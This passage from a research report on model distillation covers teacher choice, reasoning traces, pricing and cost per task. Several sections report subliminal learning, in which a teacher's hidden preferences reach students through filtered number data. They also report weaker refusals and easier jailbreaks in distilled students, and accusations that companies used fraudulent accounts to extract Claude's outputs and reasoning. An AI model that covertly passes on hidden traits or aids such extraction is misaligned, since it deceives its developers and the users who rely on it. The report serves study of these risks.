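| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
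| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

Across the 11 teachers, size had almost no correlation with the students' results (0.01 on average, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking), and the teacher's own score had only a weak one (0.23). QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the 235B model for all five students and better than R1 for four. The 4B teacher was the best of all for two students.

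These results don't necessarily contradict Kajitsuka and colleagues' finding in favor of clearly stronger teachers. The stronger teacher in that study helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, while every teacher here supplied the same number of solutions.

Yang and colleagues think that a good trace should be new to the student without being too foreign. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B were very improbable under the student's own predictions and taught it little. Traces from Magistral-Small, a 24B model, were the most probable of those compared, and they also did worse than traces in between. To find the middle ground, the researchers calculate a rank-surprisal ratio:

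$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

For each token $k$ in the trace, $p_k$ is the probability the student gives it, and $r_k$ is its rank among the student's possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. For a single token, the ratio is $r_k / (-\ln p_k)$, and a lower ratio is better. A token ranked first with a probability of 90% has a ratio of $1/0.105 = 9.5$, because there is little to learn from it. A token ranked 60th with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of $60/6.9 = 8.7$, because it is too far from anything the student would write. A token ranked second with a probability of 10% has a ratio of $2/2.3 = 0.9$.

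The ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. When Yang and colleagues used it to pick the best of 33 solutions to each problem, the 14B student scored 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for a random pick. Four of the five students did better this way than with any single teacher. Calculating the ratio reliably took only 200 traces per teacher, so a developer can compare teachers before paying for a full set of traces. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, though.

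Another remedy is to build the traces around the student's own errors. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) describes a method in which the student first attempts each problem repeatedly. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher writes corrections aimed at that misconception. If the wrong answers vary, the teacher supplies a full method. The procedure then compares the first few sentences after the error in each correct candidate, and picks the candidate where the student would be most likely to write those sentences itself. For both a 7B and an 8B student, this gave the highest average score across five mathematics tests among the methods compared.

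### Reasoning traces or a larger model

Even when a student can learn from long reasoning traces, using the same computation for a larger model that answers directly might work better. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one teacher, Qwen3-235B, which answered the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and then off, so the two training sets differed only in whether they included reasoning. The study trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes as students and evaluated them on 18 tests. These are the average scores after training on 1.3 million general prompts.

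| Student | General multiple choice, direct | General multiple choice, reasoning | Open-ended mathematics, direct | Open-ended mathematics, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.6 | 43.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3B | 72.0 | 75.6 | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B | 79.1 | 84.2 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14B | 82.3 | 90.4 | 53.6 | 74.7 |

Students that reason before answering usually do better than students of the same size that answer directly. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student that reasons beats a 14B student that answers directly. But the reasoning students wrote 7 to 15 times as many tokens as direct students of the same size. At 7 times the length, the 3B student uses about 50% more computation per answer than the 14B one.

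When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal computation, those trained to answer directly were usually more accurate than those trained to reason. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B direct student needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3B reasoning student for similar accuracy. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended questions, where the student had to write out an answer instead of choosing an option, and it did better only from about 7B parameters. The subject mattered much less than the answer format. In law, code and physics, too, reasoning was nearly worth its extra compute on open-ended tests but not on multiple-choice ones. The overall pattern was the same with a second teacher and students from Google's Gemma family.

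Boizard and colleagues give conflicting accounts of training compute. They report in one place that no reasoning student matched a direct student trained with equal compute, and in another that reasoning students with 7B or more parameters did. The advantage of reasoning students at 7B is therefore clearer in the compute needed to run them than in the compute needed to train them. The comparison also leaves out pretraining, which is reasonable for a developer who downloads a base model but not for one who has to train it. It also counts only arithmetic operations, not memory use, so a small reasoning student can still be the right choice for a device with little memory.

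Small reasoning students used a lot of computation partly because they failed so often. Their wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as their correct ones, and the smaller students often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting long answers short did not help, because the loss in accuracy offset the savings in computation.

Training on fewer reasoning traces worked better. Students that trained on direct answers first, then on reasoning for the last quarter of their examples, got most of the benefit. When the two kinds of example were shuffled together, with reasoning making up at most half, students improved at mathematics and still gave short answers.

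### Missing facts and unfamiliar problems

A model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of factual knowledge, and good training cannot raise that limit. Earlier studies summarized in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimated the limit at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a 1.5B model can store about 375 MB of facts and a 32B model about 8 GB. One of those studies estimated that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

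Extra computation does not get around this limit. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as ordinary models. A reasoning trace likewise gives a student more computation per answer but no more capacity to store facts.

Small models have the most trouble recalling rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall depends on both the model's size and how often a topic appears in its training text. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors about facts the model never stored from errors about facts it stored too imprecisely to recall. These studies concern small models in general, and few experiments directly compare a student's recall of rare facts with its teacher's.

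Distillation can add to the problem by passing on the teacher's confidence without its knowledge. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. Some students had become overconfident and invented facts. Others reached the right answer partway through, then began an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time. The analysis covers only failures, so it does not show how common they are.

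Students also tend to fall further behind on unfamiliar problems, as DeepSeek's 8B student did on newer and harder mathematics contests. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), an 8B student attempted 44 tasks of a kind it had not trained on. Its teacher solved 20, while the student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another. The student had learned from only 37 traces, so a larger training set might have narrowed the gap.

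Boizard and colleagues also trained students on mathematics alone and tested them on general open-ended tasks. The 0.5B student scored 8.2% after training on reasoning traces and 31.8% after training on direct answers to the same problems. At 14B, the scores were 69.2% and 70.8%. Compared with direct answers, reasoning traces from one subject hurt small students' performance on general tasks but hardly affected larger students.

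Reasoning can have the opposite effect on reading tasks. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. They also tested it on the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA and on QuALITY, which asks about long documents. In their own method, a second model corrects the student's attempts, and the student trains on the versions that best help it reach the right answer.

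| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| Corrected traces | 58.4 | 68.6 | 64.0 |

Training on answers alone improved the practiced task but lowered the long-document score by 10 points, while training on the corrected traces improved all three scores. The evidence on long contexts is limited to one test and one size of student, so it does not show whether small students lose more than large ones as documents grow longer.

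### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

A student can also pick up unintended traits from its teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy then named that animal as its favorite more often. They called this subliminal learning and observed it in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may also acquire related preferences.

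The effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The preference transferred best with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to its original 9%.

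*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found fewer strict requirements. Its experiments used small Pythia and OLMo models, whose training histories are public, with many training settings for each pairing. The table counts the runs in which a student's preference for the animal was stronger than in every control run.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase in those runs |
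|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

This contradicts the view in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights, although the effect was far stronger when they did. Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, contrary to Nief and colleagues' result. The two experiments used very different models and settings, and it is unclear which result applies better to large models.

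On-policy distillation transferred preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. The researchers screened the students' text for mentions of the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still favored it. Excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, but some remained between copies of the same model. Developers probably have most reason to check for inherited traits when using on-policy distillation, because it is often done within one model family. R1's students were built from other companies' models, so the kind of transfer seen with number lists is less likely. Research summarized in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that ordinary text can carry a trait between different architectures, so transfer through ordinary text may be less restricted.

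### Changes in safety behavior

Students can learn by imitation to refuse harmful requests. The students in the 2023 ChatGPT study produced less toxic text the more they trained, because they copied ChatGPT's refusals. Training on reasoning traces has often had a worse effect. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared R1's six students with the models they started from. The students gave harmful replies less often overall, but they did worse at recognizing risky content and on the other measures of refusal.

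Adding the teacher's safe answers may not fix this. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that attacks still often succeeded after R1's students were fine-tuned on safe responses from R1. The answers were safe, but the reasoning before them often contained risky patterns, such as a lack of awareness of the danger. Removing every such example would have left only 6.6% of the data.

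The students' refusals may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some requests, whether R1's 8B student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. The 7B student showed the same pattern, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. Imitation could be the reason, but the students differ from GPT-OSS-20B in many other ways.

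Simpler training examples seem to help small students. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three small models became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's refusals, meaning that prompts designed to get around their safety training worked more often. When trained only on simple refusals, two of the models became safer than before training and the third lost much less safety. All three still became worse at school mathematics.

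## Small models on the market: prices and cost per task

AI companies usually sell their models in several sizes, and the smallest can cost a few percent as much per token as the largest. This difference isn't a reliable measure of the saving from distillation, because companies often don't disclose how they trained their small models, and competition and serving software also affect prices. A model with cheaper tokens may also need more of them to finish a task.

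### What developers disclose

Alibaba's report on its six small Qwen3 models gives the fullest account of distillation. Google's 2025 technical report on the open-weight Gemma 3 family describes distilling every size, using 256 of the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. Its Gemini 2.5 report from the same year describes a similar method for the cheaper Flash tier and any smaller models. Hugging Face's review found distillation in Google's recent models too, so Gemma 4 and the newer Flash models were probably also distilled.

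Google's recent model cards do not settle whether its Flash models are distilled from larger ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "built off of" the reasoning foundation of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which could mean distillation or just shared data and methods. Later cards name earlier Flash models as the foundation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) names 3 Flash, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names 3.6 Flash, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) names 3.7 Flash. In the cheapest tier, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) names 3.1 Flash-Lite. If Google kept training the same small model, that model would retain what it first learned from a teacher, but outsiders can't tell how much it learned from later teachers.

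OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three model sizes, from largest to smallest Sol, Terra and Luna, without mentioning distillation. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether it distills its smaller Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku. Most comparisons of commercial models are therefore between models in the same family, where the smaller may or may not have been distilled from the larger.

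### List prices and scores

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first and the output price second.

| Family | Large | Medium | Small | Small model's output price as a share of the large one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | Astra, 10 / 50 | Sol, 2 / 10 | Luna, 0.10 / 0.50 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol, 4 / 20 | Terra, 2 / 12 | Luna, 0.20 / 1.20 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.1 Pro, 2 / 12 | 3.8 Flash, 0.75 / 3.75 | 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.30 / 2.50 | 21% |
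| Claude | Opus 5.5, 4 / 20 | Sonnet 5, 2 / 10 | Haiku 4.5, 1 / 5 | 25% |

Most of the figures come from OpenAI and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The price of GPT-6 Luna is from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), and the Sonnet and Haiku prices are from Google's comparisons with its own models. Token Plan lists the older GPT-5.4 at $15 per million output tokens and its mini version at $4.50, which is 30% of the full model's price.

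The shares range from 1% to 30%, but the companies' small models probably don't differ that much in relative size. The companies also choose different gaps between tiers, and they don't update every tier at once.

Google's model cards allow a rough comparison of scores. Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures how well a model works at a computer's command line. In the long-context test, the model must find particular items in about 128,000 tokens of text. GDPVal-AA compares models on office work and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess.

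| Model | Output price | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Long context | GDPVal-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $3.75 | 85.8% | 97.0% | 1525 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2.50 | 54.0% | 72.2% | 1140 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12.00 | 87.4% | 93.5% | 1578 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.50 | 59.2% | 42.7% | 1171 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10.00 | 80.4% | 81.5% | 1598 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 44.2% | 35.3% | 907 |

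The cheaper model in each pair is far behind on all three tests. The usual Elo formula implies that 3.7 Flash would win about 90% of direct comparisons with Flash-Lite on office work. The experiments on student models provide little evidence about long documents, but on the long-context test, the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic score less than half as high as the larger ones.

Part of these gaps is due to age, though, because GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 belong to earlier generations than the models above them in the table. The two Gemini models came out a month apart, so they give the cleanest comparison, but the Terminal-Bench scores may still come from different test software.

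A small model can nearly match a larger one from an earlier generation. According to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 40.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, and the older, larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Flash scored 72.1% and Pro scored 77.1%. Flash costs three quarters as much per token as Pro.

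### Why price is a poor measure of what distillation saves

Distillation raises the score a small model can reach, so customers can use a smaller model than they otherwise would, but it does not make a model of a given size cheaper to run. For example, DeepSeek's distilled 14B model easily beat its RL-trained 32B model on AIME 2024. Measuring the saving would require comparing the running costs of a distilled and an undistilled model with equal scores, and companies do not sell such pairs.

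Developers also change prices without changing the model. OpenAI launched Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of Sol's price. It then cut Luna's price by 80%, to a twenty-fifth of Sol's. The cut came three weeks after the models were introduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. If Luna stayed the same, distillation doesn't explain any of the cut.

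OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cut to greater efficiency. OpenAI used Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and to run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they lower its cost by about 30%. The remaining cost would have to fall by another 70% to match the price cut. OpenAI also mentions better request routing and context management but gives no figures for them. A lower profit margin could also explain some of the price cut, and Axios pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

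Google's prices have mostly gone the other way.

| Flash model | Input | Output | Flash-Lite model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 | | | |

Flash's output price more than tripled between versions 2.5 and 3.5, and Flash-Lite's rose sixfold. The newer models are much better and may be larger, but Google does not publish their sizes. Google then halved the price of 3.6 and 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026, and tbreak reports that 3.8 Flash has the same introductory price. A study of Flash prices could therefore find small models getting more expensive or cheaper, depending on the month it was done.

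Even a single model has several prices. Google normally charges $9 per million output tokens for 3.5 Flash, but $4.50 if the customer can wait for a batch job and $16.20 for priority. OpenAI sells a faster mode of GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the normal price, "with no change in intelligence".

Prices of open-weight models are somewhat better evidence of what a model costs to run, because any provider can host them and competition keeps margins low. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists a median price of $0.32 per million output tokens across eight providers for a model with 3.8 billion active parameters. That is about an eighth of 3.5 Flash-Lite's price, but Flash-Lite's size is unknown, so the difference could come from a larger model, a higher margin or both.

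### Cost per task

Customers pay for all the tokens a model uses, including reasoning that they never see and attempts that fail. If a customer retries until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{price per token}\times\text{tokens per attempt} + \text{cost of checking an attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

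A small model might cost one-fifth as much per token as a large one but use three times as many tokens and fail more often.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per solved task | $0.22 | $0.20 |
| The same, if checking an attempt costs $0.05 | $0.28 | $0.28 |

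The small model's fivefold advantage shrinks to about 10%, and spending five cents to check each attempt eliminates what remains. The formula also underestimates the small model's cost per task, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

The threefold difference in tokens is an assumption, but real models do differ in how many tokens they use. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ran two Gemini models on the same set of text-processing tasks. Gemini 3 Flash used 14.3 million reasoning tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 8.6 million. Flash's price per token was a quarter of Pro's, but its total bill was 36% of Pro's ($55.87 against $154.14).

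Reasoning tokens add so much to the cost of a task because they make up most of what a reasoning model writes. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculated that they accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs with reasoning switched on. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each request, found that hidden reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5-nano much more expensive per request than its price of $0.05 per million input tokens suggests. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. In the same study, Qwen-3.5-9B split the same prompts into twice as many tokens as the GPT models did.

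A large model can also use fewer tokens. The software developer Simon Willison cites a test by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks at about the same cost, although Astra's tokens are far more expensive. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

Spending more per answer can make sense when mistakes are costly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as ordinary ones but made far fewer errors.

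### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo, its open-weight model for coding and agent work, on software tasks drawn from its own businesses. Ergo solved 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon says Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 and finished about 3.5 times as fast. Opus must therefore have cost about $14 per task.

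| | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task attempted | $1.41 | about $14.10 |
| Share of tasks solved | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| Cost per task solved | $2.16 | about $16.50 |

So failures reduce Ergo's advantage from tenfold to less than eightfold. What a failure costs the customer matters more. If someone has to repair each failed task by hand at a cost of $F$, the two models cost the same when

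$$1.41 + 0.346F = 14.10 + 0.147F$$

which gives $F \approx \$64$. Ergo is the better buy if a failure costs less than that, and Opus if it costs more. For a professional programmer, $64 is probably less than an hour's pay, so Opus could easily be cheaper on work where mistakes are hard to notice or fix.

If an automatic test can detect failures, the customer can start with Ergo and pass only the failed tasks to Opus. At these prices, that would cost about $6.30 per task, less than half as much as using Opus for everything. (It could cost more in practice, because the tasks that Ergo fails are probably harder than average.)

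The gap in quality also depends on the test. Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but on Amazon's test of very long tasks Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Ergo still cost a tenth as much per attempt on those long tasks, Opus would cost only about 3.4 times as much per solved task.

An independent trial found a smaller saving. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had each model turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how Amazon bills stored text, and Opus cost $1.04. Ergo used 23% more output tokens than Opus and produced 20 verified links to Opus's 32. This was one run of one task, but it suggests that a tenfold saving in one company's coding test may be only threefold to fivefold elsewhere.

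Amazon presents Ergo as a fast, inexpensive model for agents. Ergo is not known to have been distilled from Opus, the model it is compared with. Large savings are also possible without new training. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark that tailored the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The costs exclude the developers' time.

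### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked prices across the whole market over several years. It chose six benchmarks and used the scores of well-known models as milestones. For each milestone, it fitted a trend to the price of the cheapest model that did at least as well. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone, and the fastest declines came in the last year of the data.

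The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi 4 both set new low prices during that period. Google has said that it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger 1.5 Pro, and Microsoft trained Phi 4 partly on text generated by GPT-4. So distillation helped produce some of the cheapest models, though this doesn't show how much they would have cost without it.

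Epoch AI's calculation uses the price per token, so it doesn't account for changes in the number of tokens a model needs, which can also fall quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarizes other Epoch AI data, compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens at high effort, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million at low effort.

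In 2025, Epoch AI also looked at how long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer. On several benchmarks, the best open-weight models that fit on a single high-end gaming chip lagged the best models of any size by a year or less. Epoch AI named distillation, better chips and the growth of open-weight models as likely reasons, but did not estimate how much distillation contributed. The lag is probably longer for abilities that benchmarks cover poorly, such as recalling rare facts.

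### What caused the fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time, which gives the cost of running the whole test, and covered April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted a regression:

$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

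Here $t$ is time, and the logit stretches differences between scores near 0% or 100%. $\beta_2$ shows how quickly the cost falls at a fixed score. The main results include only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score.

To isolate the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, because providers can't charge much more than those models cost to run. They then divided out the effect of better chips, which lower the cost of the same computation by about 30% per year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Their estimates imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to the total.

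| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition and other market effects | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic factor is similar on both tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but the uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond. The estimate also depends on using only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, costs on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 1.2 per year, less than better chips alone would explain.

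Distillation is part of the algorithmic factor, along with better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and everything else that reduces the computation needed for a task. Gundlach and colleagues do not measure these effects separately. They suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs might explain why costs fell faster at high scores, by 31 times per year in the highest-scoring group on GPQA-Diamond compared with 1.7 times in the lowest. They also found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high costs, which makes that design a serious alternative to distillation as the explanation.

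Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also gives software most of the credit. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. The decline sped up around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for $0.14 per million input tokens. Du assigns almost none of the fall in costs to better chips and about 104% to a residual, meaning whatever the measured inputs do not explain. (It can exceed 100% because other factors pushed costs up slightly.)

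Du attributes this residual to mixture-of-experts designs and faster ways of running models, and does not list distillation. But a residual cannot show which improvements produced it. Du also sorts models into tiers by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower tier, which could distort the trends. The conclusion that chips contributed nothing is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 1.4 per year, which comes from direct data on chip prices and performance.

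None of these studies isolates distillation's share of the savings. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which models the cost of running AI, also lists it as one of several sources of savings whose combined size is still an open question. Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough upper limit. If distillation accounted for the entire algorithmic factor, it would explain about 70% of the yearly fall in price on GPQA-Diamond and about half on the AIME-style problems, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its direct share must be smaller, because that factor also includes other improvements. Distillation may also lower prices indirectly, since a cheap student model can force competitors to cut theirs, but that effect would be counted as competition.

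## Companies that distill their competitors' models

Many of the cheap open-weight models that push prices down come from Chinese developers. American companies and officials accuse several of these developers of training on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini without permission. The cases are evidence of how far a company can get by learning from a leading competitor's outputs, at a scale no published experiment has matched. The accusers have released counts of requests but not the data itself, and outsiders don't know how much of it the accused companies trained on.

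### Accusations and replies

When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning traces. DeepSeek wrote in its R1 paper that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added such answers on purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

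Anthropic gave more detailed figures the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewording answers on politically sensitive topics |
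| Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. They considered DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models.

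Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list the models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of these, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after the original R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used the models released after R1 only for later models or updates, so the list is little evidence of how it made the original R1.

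China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

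Some Chinese researchers have published papers about training models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

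### What a buyer of outputs lacks

A company that pays for access to a closed model usually gets neither the model's full output probabilities nor most of its reasoning, so it has to train its student model on incomplete traces. The missing reasoning probably matters more, since student models trained on ChatGPT's final answers in 2023 mostly learned its style.

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that outputs without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Anthropic's account suggests that the companies it accused had this problem. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts and checks from which student models learn to correct themselves.

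Agents expose more to copying because their actions are visible. A coding agent's commands and edits have to reach the user's computer, where a customer can record them even if the reasoning is hidden. This may be one reason Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on tool use. Another may be that tool use is, according to Anthropic, one of Claude's most distinctive strengths.

A buyer can also use a closed model to grade a student model's attempts or write practice tasks for RL. Lambert doubts that grading helps much, because the graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to run on every attempt.

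### The exchanges compared with published datasets

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies this range to each company and compares the results with published datasets. The sizes of the public fine-tuning datasets Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 come from Lambert's course.

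| Dataset | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Training set for R1's students | 800,000 | 4.3 billion |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

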